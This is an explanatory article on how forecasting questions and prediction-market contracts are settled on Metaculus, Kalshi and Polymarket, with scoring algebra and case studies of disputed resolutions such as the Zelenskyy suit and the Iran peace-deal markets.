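# Forecasting the resolution wording versus forecasting the real-world event

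## What a forecasting question contains and how it is settled

A forecasting question is a question about the future with written rules for deciding later which answer was right. Forecasters give a probability while the outcome is still open. Websites such as Metaculus collect these probabilities and score them. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket let people trade contracts that pay a dollar if a given answer turns out right, so a contract's price works as a rough probability. AI systems now forecast on all these platforms, and developers use settled questions to evaluate and train them.

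A forecaster could try to predict three different things about a question. The first is the underlying event, which is what the people who pose the question want to know about. The second is that event as defined by the question's rules, called resolution criteria, including the fine print. The third is the answer that a resolver (a member of staff, a committee, a body of voters or an AI system) records after applying those rules. Scores and payouts depend only on the recorded answer. The three usually agree, but a lot can be at stake when they don't. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a $345 million Polymarket market on a peace deal with Iran went into dispute in June 2026 because an interim agreement might not count as the "permanent" peace that the contract required.

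### One question, part by part

The table shows an invented question about golf, with clauses modeled on real Kalshi contracts. Golf tournaments start with a large field and eliminate the lower-placed players partway through. Players who remain have "made the cut".

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Title | Will Player A make the cut at Tournament T? |
| Criteria | Yes if A advances past the primary cut, normally after 36 holes. Otherwise No. |
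| Fine print | A player who survives the primary cut and goes out at a secondary cut still counts as having made it. If A withdraws before teeing off in the first round, the exchange sets a last fair price and pays that. Corrections published after the deadline do not count. |
| Source | The tour that runs the tournament; failing that, ESPN; failing that, the Associated Press |
| Deadline | 10:00 a.m. Eastern time on the day after the final round |

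The rules on secondary cuts and withdrawals come from Kalshi's golf contract. The ranked list of sources and the bar on late corrections follow Kalshi's *FOOTBALLGAMEWIN*, the terms for bets on football games, and the ten o'clock deadline is one that Kalshi uses in another contract. (Kalshi's documents also contain the term "Underlying", which there means the official result that settles the bet. It is not the underlying event in the sense used here.)

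Suppose a sponsor looks at this question to learn whether A will be on television on the last day. A makes the primary cut on Friday but is eliminated at the secondary cut on Saturday. A won't be on television on Sunday, but under the fine print the answer is Yes. Now suppose a clerk at the exchange sees that A's name is missing from Sunday's results and enters No. That answer is wrong under the question's wording, but it happens to be more useful to the sponsor than the correct one.

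Without the secondary-cut clause, the question would be harder to resolve. A made one cut and missed another, so the literal reading of "make the cut", the answer based on the words alone, would be open to argument. A resolver would have to use the intended reading, the answer that fits what the author evidently meant to ask. Authors write fine print largely to spare resolvers that step, but they can only cover situations they anticipated.

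### Metaculus: staff decide

On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can settle a public question. Once the criteria have been met, or can no longer be met, an administrator resolves a yes-or-no question as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. Metaculus reserves Ambiguous for cases where nobody can establish what happened, because reports conflict or a source has stopped publishing. It uses Annulled when the facts are clear but the question is flawed, for instance because it rested on an assumption that turned out to be false. In both cases the question ends without a Yes or No, and no forecaster receives a score. The Annulled label dates only from April 2023, so older questions that failed for either reason are labelled Ambiguous.

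Metaculus's stated policy is to follow the written resolution criteria wherever it can. It compares the criteria to a legal contract and defends the policy on grounds of fairness. If two people read the criteria carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the crowd's combined forecast will mix answers to two different questions. If the background text on the question page conflicts with the criteria, the criteria take precedence.

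The question writer's intention still affects how a question is settled. Metaculus gives the hypothetical example of a question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. Read literally, the answer has been Yes since 1945, but common sense shows that the writer means a new detonation. Common sense did not lead to a Yes or No for a real question on whether Facebook would implement a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. The feature already existed when the question opened, and the writer had not known. Administrators took the question to be about the first such feature and settled it as Ambiguous.

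Named sources raise the same difficulty. A question about electoral votes according to the Electoral College is about what that body does. A question about COVID-19 deaths according to the CDC, the US public health agency, is probably about the deaths themselves, with the agency's count as an acceptable proxy. Metaculus concedes that it is often impossible to tell whether the question's author meant the source's report or the underlying event. If a source disappears or becomes inadequate, administrators try to find a functional equivalent, unless the question rules that out.

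Administrators may also clarify a question while it is open, but they are wary of doing so late, when changing its meaning would damage forecasts already made. They can re-settle a question if the first ruling was wrong given the information available at the time. For a few questions it considers especially important, Metaculus names a Resolution Council in advance, an individual or group whose judgment decides the answer.

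### Kalshi: the exchange decides

Kalshi, an American exchange, settles its own contracts. When a contract expires, staff take the figure or result from the source named in the contract and check whether it falls within the "payout criterion", the set of outcomes that count as Yes. Each contract on the winning side then pays its holder a dollar. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, settlement takes from one hour to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the source publishes.

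Under Kalshi's rulebook of January 2025, if nobody can determine whether the criterion was met, Kalshi decides the payouts and may use the last traded price. For example, if a contract last traded at 10 cents, the Yes side receives 10 cents and the No side receives 90. If there is no such price, or Kalshi thinks it unfair, an Outcome Review Committee decides the split. Kalshi can also call in that committee before any settlement, at its sole discretion. The committee then has 24 hours to rule, and its ruling is final. Kalshi may also replace the named source or move the expiration date after trading has begun. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* describes a further amendment, of March 2026, which allows a contract centred on a person who dies to settle at the last price before the death.

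Traders have little recourse. According to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, the review committee is part of Kalshi's own board, and there is no arbitration, independent appeal or outside ombudsman.

Some gaps between the event and the recorded answer are deliberate. Under one Kalshi sports contract, if a league strips a team of its title before the expiration date, the revised result governs. If the league does so afterwards, the original settlement stands. This is a reasonable cutoff, since an exchange has to pay people at some point, but the record can go on showing a champion the league no longer recognises. Other gaps are mistakes. Kalshi's *market bug bounty program* offers rewards to users who find errors in contract rules, and one of its examples is a contract where an illustration uses the word "nominated" while the payout criterion requires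 Senate confirmation.

### Polymarket: a proposal, a bond and sometimes a vote

Polymarket runs on a blockchain and leaves most settlement to a separate protocol called UMA, whose token holders vote on contested answers. Polymarket tells traders that a market's title describes the question and its rules determine how it resolves.

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours anyone may dispute the proposal by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
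3. A first dispute discards the proposal and opens a new round, with a new proposal and another two-hour window.
4. A second dispute sends the question to UMA. People argue the case and post evidence on UMA's Discord server for 24 to 48 hours, and token holders then vote for about 48 hours more.

Polymarket says a disputed question takes four to six days in total to resolve. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the bond. If the vote upholds the proposal, the proposer collects half of the disputer's bond, according to Polymarket's page on disputes. The bonds are tiny compared with the money in a large market, so they probably deter carelessness better than they deter a trader with a big position. Votes are counted by token, so large holders have more say.

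Most questions are settled without a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed Polymarket's settlement history from blockchain records and found 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes, about one dispute per hundred proposals. A final answer can be Yes, No or an even split that pays each side 50 cents. A "too early" response pays nobody and starts another round.

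The same records show that a question's rules can change while its market is live. Polymarket can publish "additional context" on a live market, though its policy forbids these notes from altering the fundamental intent of the question. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications from question creators and matched clarifications to rounds of settlement in 1,711 instances. In 1,426 of those instances, the clarification came after the request for an answer was on the blockchain, where it is normally placed when the market is set up, but before anyone had proposed an answer. A forecaster who read the rules on the first day may therefore have read different rules from those the voters applied.

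Nechepurenko also notes a discrepancy over who may propose a market's outcome. According to Polymarket's public page, anyone can, but newer UMA contracts can restrict the role to an approved list. He does not determine which rule applied to any given market.

### What the score measures

Forecasters' scores depend on the recorded answer, which shapes their incentives. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the recorded answer, which counts as 1 for Yes and 0 for No, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the record is Yes and 0.64 if it is No, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The crowd forecast on Metaculus averaged 0.108 on questions settled in 2021.

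Let q be the probability that the recorded answer is Yes. The expected score of a forecast r is then

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero when r = q, so the best report is q, the probability of a recorded Yes. The probability of the event, p, does not appear in the formula, and a forecaster who reports p instead of q incurs an average penalty of (p − q)².

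To connect the two probabilities we need to know how often the record matches the event. Let s be the chance of a recorded Yes if the event happens, and f the chance of a recorded Yes if it does not. Then

q = s·p + f·(1 − p).

In the golf example, f covers the case where a player goes out on Saturday and still counts as a Yes. A value of s below 1 allows for cases where the event happens but isn't recorded, perhaps because the source published late or the criteria were too narrow.

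The values s = 0.9 and f = 0.05 are used here as an illustration, not as an estimate for any platform. If an event has a probability of 60%, q = 0.54 + 0.02, or 56%, which is close to p. If the probability is 2%, q = 0.018 + 0.049, or 6.7%, which is more than three times p, and nearly three quarters of the recorded Yeses would be for events that did not happen. With these values, p and q are equal at one third. A recorded Yes is more likely than the event when p is below one third, and less likely when p is above it.

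The Brier penalty for ignoring all this is small in both cases, about 0.002, but the error matters more to a trader. Someone who takes the 2% at face value will sell Yes contracts at 5 cents, expecting to make 3 cents on each, and will lose 1.7 cents on average.

The values of s and f depend on the question and on how events turn out. A near miss is far more likely to receive a mistaken or generous Yes than a year in which nothing happens, so a single f for all questions would be a crude average. The identity also assumes that the record ends up as Yes or No. If the question can be annulled, every probability in the identity must be conditional on the question being scored. An even split on Polymarket is easier to handle, because the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is the average payout, counting half-payouts.

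### How good AI forecasters are now

An adjustment of four or five percentage points starts to matter once a forecaster is good enough that larger errors don't hide it, and the best AI systems now are. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. ForecastBench, the institute's ongoing benchmark, mixes questions generated from data series with questions taken from prediction platforms. On the platform questions, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the median superforecaster forecast, which no named system had done before.

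The human side of that comparison dates from 2024, when the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions. The institute bridges the gap since then with a statistical extrapolation that it acknowledges grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work to clients, objected in *Not So Fast* that the baseline was a July 2024 snapshot of individuals working largely alone and rarely updating their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

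Good Judgment also complained about copying, because on an earlier version of the test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A market price already reflects traders' guesses about how the resolver will rule, so a system that repeats the price can predict recorded answers well without understanding the rules.

Metaculus avoids the stale baseline by having professionals and bots forecast the same questions in the same season. In its spring 2026 contest, it compared the combined forecast of ten leading bots with that of ten professionals on 99 questions. The bot team scored −1.25 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy and a negative number favours the humans. The score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports a smaller gap for the summer round,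 with a score of −0.26 that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

Neither contest was designed to separate forecasting the event from forecasting the wording. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots contains the title, background, criteria and fine print, and states that the criteria will determine the outcome, so those bots are instructed to forecast how the question will resolve under its written criteria. The spring comparison excluded questions that had been annulled or had other settlement problems, which removed many of the cases where a forecaster's reading of the rules would have mattered most.

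A forecast can depend on how an ambiguous question is read. Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a small trial on whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. Two AI forecasting systems gave 7% and 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one resolved an ambiguity in the wording.

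## Disputes over what a word meant

Some disputed questions involve no missing information. People can look at the photographs, replay the broadcast or read the announcement and still disagree about whether a word in the criteria applies. Once the event has happened, knowing more about the world doesn't help a forecaster much with such a question, because the remaining uncertainty is about how the resolver will use the word.

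### Zelenskyy's suit

In February 2025 a reporter at the White House asked Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, why he wasn't wearing a suit. Zelenskyy, who wore military-style clothes even on formal occasions, answered that he would wear a "костюм" once the war was over. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* notes that the Ukrainian word can mean a uniform or a coordinated outfit as well as a business suit, so its meaning was open to dispute before anyone had placed a bet.

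On 22 May, Polymarket opened a market on whether Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the criteria. For a Yes, images of him "wearing a suit" had to be taken and published between 22 May and 30 June 2025. AI-generated or edited images did not count. The criteria did not define a suit, and they ended with the sentence "The resolution source will be a consensus of credible reporting."

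On 24 June Zelenskyy came to the NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket, a collared shirt and matching trousers, without a tie. Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* says the jacket and trousers appeared to be made of the same fabric, though their shape was less traditional than classic Western tailoring. The BBC and the New York Post both called the outfit a suit, and DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* says most outlets that covered the event did too. An account named Polymarket Intel, which Protos describes as official and 404 Media describes as community-run, also called it a suit. The difference matters a little, because a post by the company would be some evidence of how it understood its own question.

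The Yes side had the stronger argument from the text. Calvin Hamilton, a member of the UMA community, argued on Discord that the criteria depended on whether the media believed the outfit was a suit, not on whether voters believed it, and that the media plainly believed it was.

The No side pointed to the stylised jacket and the missing tie, but its best argument was precedent. Zelenskyy had worn a similar outfit in May, and UMA had decided then that it wasn't a suit. Traders can fairly expect consistent rulings, since otherwise they cannot know what they are buying. UMA voters also had a financial reason to follow the May ruling if they expected others to, because, according to DL News, voters in the minority pay a penalty. But the May decision was about the jacket itself, so it could not establish what newspapers would call a similar one in June, and on Hamilton's reading only that counted.

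In the first dispute, many voters said it was too early to rule. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market then went to Yes on 1 July, was disputed again and ended at No. Losing traders accused large UMA holders of manipulating the result. UMA's co-founder denied it, and The Defiant says there is no proof.

DL News put the trading volume at about $14 million around the end of June. The final total was $242 million, and The Defiant says more than 57% of it, or about $138 million, came in the last six days, after the market should have been settled. People trading that late were betting on the outcome of a vote rather than forecasting what Zelenskyy would wear.

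The underlying event is harder to identify. People may have wanted to know whether Zelenskyy would give up military dress for a formal occasion while the war continued, which he did, or whether he would wear the sort of suit the White House reporter had in mind, which he arguably didn't. A menswear expert whom Wired consulted, and whom The Defiant quotes, said that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that "most people would not think of that as a suit." The ruling therefore fits one everyday idea of a suit, but it is much harder to reconcile with the resolution text's sentence about credible reporting.

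### Cardi B's performance

In February 2026, Kalshi's market on who would "perform" at the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, led to a dispute even though its fine print defined the word. The rapper Cardi B had appeared in Bad Bunny's halftime show. According to the law firm Steptoe, she danced briefly in the background and mouthed lyrics alongside other entertainers, with no microphone, instrument or audible singing. Kalshi's market had attracted more than $47.3 million in trading, and a similar one on Polymarket more than $10 million.

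In ordinary English, the case for Yes is good. She danced live on stage in a show, and people call dancers performers. Polymarket took roughly this view and settled its contract as Yes because it judged that her live, in-person presence was a performance under its rules.

Kalshi's rulebook, by contrast, favored No. It provided that "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments" was not a performance, which changed the dispute from whether she had performed to whether she had sung. But she had mouthed the lyrics, which the definition did not address, and viewers cannot tell whether someone moving her lips without a microphone in a loud stadium is making any sound.

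Kalshi treated the case as an ambiguity that its rules didn't cover, froze trading and settled at the last traded price, paying 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No. One trader who had backed Yes complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi. He or she alleged that the settlement violated the Commodity Exchange Act and sought about $3,700. The CFTC distanced itself from the dispute and emphasised that prediction markets operate under their own rulebooks, which the agency does not write.

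By paying at the last price, 26 cents, Kalshi turned the traders' own estimate of the outcome into the outcome used for scoring, so the market's final forecast was automatically perfect. A forecaster who had given Cardi B a 5% chance on both platforms would have a squared error of 0.04 on Kalshi and 0.90 on Polymarket, even though both markets were about the same performance.

Polymarket's recorded answer agreed with a natural description of the event. On Kalshi, the wording already differed from the event because the rulebook excluded something that many viewers would call performing, and the payout then matched neither a Yes nor a No.

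Steptoe advises exchanges to define their key terms and name authoritative sources, such as broadcast footage, in advance. Neither would have been enough here, because Kalshi already had a definition and everybody had seen the footage. The firm also recommends testing contracts against edge cases, including ambiguous roles on stage, before trading opens. That seems more useful, because a drafter who had pictured a guest miming in the background would have had to decide whether miming counted as singing.

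### A "permanent" peace

The US–Iran question of June 2026 at first looks like another dispute over one word. By the middle of the month, traders had staked $345 million on Polymarket contracts with different deadlines. The most contested was on whether there would be a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) gives the main rule. An agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or make a lasting peace clear in some other way. Chepkova's *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* (2026) adds that temporary agreements did not qualify.

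Over the weekend before the deadline, the two governments announced a deal. President Trump wrote that it was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council confirmed that the countries had finalised a memorandum of understanding. The best evidence for a Yes was a statement by Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif. According to *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, a Chinese news report by 杨, Sharif had described the agreement as an immediate and permanent termination of military operations, which is very close to the wording of the rule.

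Opponents answered that nobody had yet signed a final document and that parts of the deal would last only 60 days. How strong the second objection is depends on what the 60 days applied to, and the accounts differ. Chepkova and 杨 write of a 60-day reopening of the Strait of Hormuz. The Block reports that critics said the agreement included a 60-day ceasefire. According to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026), the memorandum committed the two sides to 60 days of negotiations towards a final agreement.

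Whoever wrote the rule must have meant to exclude a 60-day ceasefire. A 60-day limit on shipping arrangements, or on talks about sanctions and Iran's nuclear programme, is easier to reconcile with a permanent end to the fighting, since countries can stop a war for good and keep negotiating about other things. So this dispute was less purely about the meaning of a word than the other two. People disagreed partly about what the memorandum provided, and those who agreed on that could still disagree about what "permanent" meant.

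The rule also had a loophole for the Yes side. Read literally, "permanently" in "have ended or will permanently cease" applies only to "cease", so a document declaring that hostilities had ended could qualify without saying that the end was permanent. The exclusion of temporary agreements narrowed the loophole but did not fully close it, because it left unclear whether the whole agreement had to be permanent or only the end of the fighting.

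By 17 June more than 99% of the voting power had gone to Yes, according to The Block. That same day, after the deadline, Trump told reporters that the agreement was a memorandum of understanding and that "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them". The remark supports the No side's view of the deal, but it doesn't change what the governments had announced by 15 June.

NEWSru.co.il reports that Polymarket closed the market as Yes, after traders had staked almost $480 million in total on a permanent agreement. Losing traders objected that the formal signing did not take place until 17 June. They also complained that a few large holders had decided a vote with 565 participants, and that some voters had bet on the outcome. They said they would go to court. The Block describes the question as whether the two countries would agree to a deal. If that was the question, the late signature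 matters less than the 60 days.

As with the suit, much of the trading came late. 杨 reports a trading volume of $66 million for the 15 June contract when the dispute had just begun. Struct (2026), a site that displays Polymarket trades, later showed $144 million, so more than half of the trading happened while people were arguing about the wording. Struct also showed Yes at 100% for the contracts with deadlines at the end of June, July and December. Because a deal that counts by 15 June also counts by every later date, one decision about "permanent" settled all of these contracts.

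Later events have not fit the word well. Al Bawaba's *'The US will invade Iran before 2027'* (2026) reported in early August that Trump had called off strikes and given Iran a "last chance" to sign a deal. This doesn't prove that the voters misread the rules, which concerned what an agreement indicated in June rather than how long peace would last. A treaty can promise permanent peace and fail within months. Whether Yes fit the rules is still arguable, but it would have misled anyone who consulted the market to learn whether the war was over.

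### Two questions from a tournament without stakes

Wording can mislead forecasters even when they have no money on the outcome. From 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament for university-based teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that forecasters on the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, however accurate they were. Leader boards showed the best Brier scores, so a forecaster who misread a question lost only some standing.

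One question was whether French or Swiss investigators would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The investigators did find it. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls that some forecasters with strong views took the question as an attack on Israel. They treated it as a question about whether Israel had killed Arafat, were sure that it hadn't, and answered accordingly. Tetlock, who co-led the project, calls this attribute substitution, which means answering a different question from the one asked.

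The criteria concerned a laboratory finding of polonium in Arafat's remains, and polonium could have got there in several ways. The best forecasters listed those ways, with an Israeli assassination as only one of them, and arrived at a higher probability. Forecasters who focused on whether Israel had murdered him did worse as a result, even if they were right about Israel. They had a fair case for treating the accusation as the underlying event, since few people would ask about the polonium if they didn't suspect murder. But the text and the recorded answer agreed, and both left the murder question open.

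Another question in the tournament was whether there would be "a lethal confrontation involving government forces" in the East or South China Sea before 2012. Its wording covered more than the concern behind it. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives "Sino-Japanese clashes in the East China Sea" as an example of the tournament's topics. In his lecture, Tetlock explains that such clashes are of interest because each is a small sign of whether China is becoming more aggressive.

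*Confidence and accuracy appendix* lists the question as closing on 11 December 2011, almost three weeks early. It reportedly closed because a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death in a fishing dispute. The date fits this account but does not prove it. If the report is right, the literal reading favours Yes, because a coast guard officer belongs to a government force and the confrontation was lethal. The location fits only on a loose reading, since the killing took place in the Yellow Sea, which many maps separate from the East China Sea. However, the killing is poor evidence about Beijing's intentions and very different from a clash between China and Japan. The recorded answer would then have matched the question's wording but not the event that analysts cared about.

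The organisers asked again in January 2012, this time about a "significant" lethal confrontation. A later version, Good Judgment Open's *Will there be a lethal confrontation in the South or East China* (2018), went further and required a confrontation between the military, militia or law enforcement personnel of China and those of another country, with at least one death among them. An ordinary fisherman would not count. But the same page mentions that some of China's forces had once posed as fishermen, so after another stabbing, instead of arguing about the wording, a resolver might have had to do the harder work of finding out who the supposed fisherman was working for. No such case arose, and the question closed as No.

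Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance that helps explain these disputes. Questions that a resolver can settle beyond dispute tend to be about small matters, but policymakers care about large ones. He suggests asking many small questions about each large one, so that a single odd result, such as a death in a fishing dispute, has little effect on the overall picture.

### What changes when the press decides

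Question writers who can't define a word sometimes rely on press reports instead, as in the suit market. Other Polymarket contracts also include the clause about credible reporting. Struct shows it in the rules of a question on whether the US–Iran deal would be physically signed, where it supplements official information from the two governments. The clause makes sense there because most traders can't attend a signing ceremony, but reporters can find out whether one took place.

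Reporters were no better placed than traders to judge whether Zelenskyy was wearing a suit, because both were looking at the same pictures and further reporting would not have changed what was in them. A headline writer who uses "black suit" wants a short phrase that readers will understand, and probably has no opinion on whether the jacket would satisfy a contract. If ten newspapers use the phrase, that shows it is a natural one to use, but it is weaker evidence that ten journalists considered the question and agreed.

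So the clause replaces the question of what a suit is with another question of meaning. Somebody has to decide which outlets are credible, how many make a consensus, and whether a headline counts if the article beneath it describes the clothes more carefully. The harder problem is whether the clause covers only the facts, such as whether a photograph is authentic and when it was taken, or also lets news reports decide what "suit" means. Hamilton's argument needs the wider scope, while the argument from the May precedent works best with the narrower one.

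A little algebra shows how much depends on this. Let c be the chance that credible outlets agree in calling the outfit a suit, and d the chance that voters let the outlets' usage decide the matter. Let w be the chance that voters would call it a suit if they used their own judgment. Treating c and d as independent, the probability of a recorded Yes is

q = d·c + (1 − d)·w.

By the end of June c was close to 1, because the headlines were out, and the May ruling suggested that w was low. With illustrative values of c = 0.95 and w = 0.10, q = 0.10 + 0.85d, which ranges from 10% if voters are certain to ignore the newspapers to 95% if they are certain to follow them. A forecaster who thought the two equally likely would have said 52.5%, even after seeing every relevant photograph and headline.

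## Disputes over evidence, deadlines and special clauses

People can agree on what happened and what the words mean but still disagree about how a forecasting question should resolve, because the answer also depends on rules about what counts as proof, when that proof must exist and which exceptions apply. Under these rules, a question can resolve No when the event happened, Yes when it didn't, or with a payout that matches neither answer.

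### Strategy's 32 bitcoin

Polymarket ran a series of contracts on whether Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by various dates. The company holds more than 840,000 bitcoin, and its leader, Michael Saylor, had promised never to sell. According to Galaxy (2026), a financial firm that itself held Yes shares, a contract would settle as Yes if Strategy "sells any of its Bitcoin" by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the date in the title. The main sources for settling it were information from the company and blockchain data, with credible reporting as a backup.

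On 1 June 2026 Strategy disclosed in a regulatory filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin, for about $2.5 million, between 26 and 31 May. The price of Yes in Polymarket's 31 May contract jumped from 10 cents to about 80. At 1 p.m. that day Polymarket added a note to the market's page saying that none of the named sources had "confirmed that MicroStrategy sold Bitcoin within the market's timeframe" and that confirmation "outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Yes fell below one cent within seconds. Traders disputed the proposed No twice, which sent the question to UMA's token holders, and 98.6% of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

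The last sentence of Polymarket's note produced this result. The original text set a deadline for the sale but not for the evidence. The filing proves a Yes if only the date of the sale matters, but it came a day too late if the public must also have confirmation by the deadline.

Requiring confirmation is defensible because a market has to stop accepting evidence at some point. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that someone had proposed No before traders noticed the filing. No was the right answer on the evidence then available, and it would have become final if nobody had challenged it. Kalshi writes cutoffs for evidence into some of its contracts.

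But Polymarket had not written one into this contract. Galaxy accepts that someone could argue in good faith that a market can't settle on information that didn't exist at the cutoff, but replies that the original rules didn't include that requirement either. The choice of sources also supports the Yes side. A company normally reports a sale after making it, so anyone who names the company as the main source should expect the evidence to arrive late.

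We can't learn much about the original wording from the lopsided vote. Polymarket officially treats its notes as guidance for voters, but Galaxy says voters treat them as binding. A trader known as willo2, who lost money, gave the same reason for saying the voters had no choice. The voters were probably applying the note, so we don't know how they would have ruled without it.

A forecaster could have allowed for the missing rule in advance. Let p be the probability of a sale by the deadline, ℓ the share of such sales that the public would learn about only afterwards, and k the chance that the resolver would insist on confirmation by the deadline. Then

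q = p(1 − kℓ).

Suppose the company is equally likely to sell on any day of a 31-day month and discloses each sale a week later. Then ℓ is 7/31, or about 23%. With p = 10% and k = 50%, q is 8.9%, so the gap in the rules hardly affects the forecast. After the filing, the sale and its late disclosure are both certain, so p and ℓ are 1 and q is 1 − k. The forecast then depends only on how the resolver will treat late evidence.

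After the filing, one trader bought about 700,000 Yes shares at around 76 cents and described the purchase as free arbitrage, meaning a profit without risk. At that price, the trade breaks even if k is 24%. The sellers evidently preferred taking that price to keeping the risk.

The contracts for 30 June and 31 December settled as Yes without a dispute. The same sale counted for both because the filing had arrived well before their deadlines.

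### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025, Polymarket resolved a market to Yes on a deal that two governments had not yet made. The question was whether Ukraine would agree before April to give Donald Trump rare earth metals. Under the full rules, shown on Struct, a Yes required the United States and Ukraine to "agree to any deal" by 31 March that explicitly involved Ukrainian rare earth elements. An announcement was enough, even if the deal never took effect. The resolution source was official information from the two governments.

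CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) describes the contract as a bet on a signed deal, but the rules did not require a signature. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, relays an ABC News report that Ukraine and the United States had agreed terms and that, according to a senior Ukrainian official, President Zelenskyy could sign on a trip to Washington. The Yes side could therefore argue that, on a generous reading, agreeing terms counted as agreeing to a deal.

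The rule about sources makes that reading hard to defend, because a press report about terms is not an announcement by two governments. A deal that a president could sign on a coming trip may also still fall through. Polymarket had issued a clarification that it was too early to settle because the countries had reached no mutual agreement, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

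The vote went the other way, with help from a holder of about 1.3 million UMA tokens. CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025) reports that the probability of Yes rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, almost a week before the deadline. A Polymarket spokesperson wrote on Discord that the market had "resolved against the expectations of our users and our clarification." The company nevertheless stood by the voting process, said this wasn't a "market failure" and refused refunds. Traders had put about $7 million into the market, though CoinDesk found that the biggest winner made only about $55,000 and the biggest loser lost about $73,000.

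A forecaster who agreed with the market's 9% on 24 March received a squared error of 0.83. If the question had been recorded as No, the error would have been 0.008, and nothing had happened between the two governments to justify the difference.

The case also contradicts Galaxy's statement that UMA voters have never overturned a Polymarket clarification. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* repeats an X user's claim that Polymarket issued its clarification only after voters had committed their votes. If so, they could not have followed it. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that a forecaster should check when a clarification was issued as well as its content.

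Polymarket tightened the wording for the next month. Struct shows that the April contract required the countries to "enact or sign" a deal and defined "enacted" as officially signed or formally adopted by both parties. The new wording removed the argument about agreed terms, but it could not guarantee that voters would check for a signature.

### Khamenei's death

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Kalshi had a market titled "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?", with contracts for several deadlines. According to *Class Action Complaint* (Risch and Gliksman, 2026), under the summary on the trading page, the earliest contract would settle as Yes if he left office before 1 March. A further clause covered a leader who "leaves solely because they have died", in which case Kalshi would pay both sides based on the last traded price before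 the death.

Kalshi stopped trading at about 3 p.m. Eastern time that day and applied the clause. Its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said the clause had been in the published rules from the start. DeFi Rate confirms that it appears in the WLEADEROUT product certification Kalshi filed with the CFTC.

Adam Risch and Yonatan Gliksman, two traders who had bought Yes, sued Kalshi in a federal court in California on 5 March and asked to represent other Yes holders. They allege breach of contract and fraud, among other things. The complaint puts the total trading volume across all the deadlines at $54 million, which is much more than Kalshi could have owed on the contracts for one deadline. CP24 (2026) mistakenly describes the $54 million as the unpaid amount in dispute.

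The plaintiffs' strongest argument is about disclosure. They say the summary did not mention death, and they believe Kalshi added a prominent warning only after the strikes had begun. They also quote an email in which Kalshi told users it understood that many of them "did not have a full understanding of the rules for this market." In that email, Kalshi acknowledged the confusion but maintained that its rules were clear, and it did not concede that the clause was missing. Whether a clause in the full terms is enough when the summary omits it is a legal question, and the complaint presents only the plaintiffs' side.

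Kalshi refunded fees and covered net losses, and Mansour said no trader ended up with a loss, though some traders disputed this. The plaintiffs want the full payout, not just their stakes back. Gliksman spent about $100 on 1,451 contracts on the day of the strikes, which would have paid $1,451 if Kalshi had settled the market as Yes.

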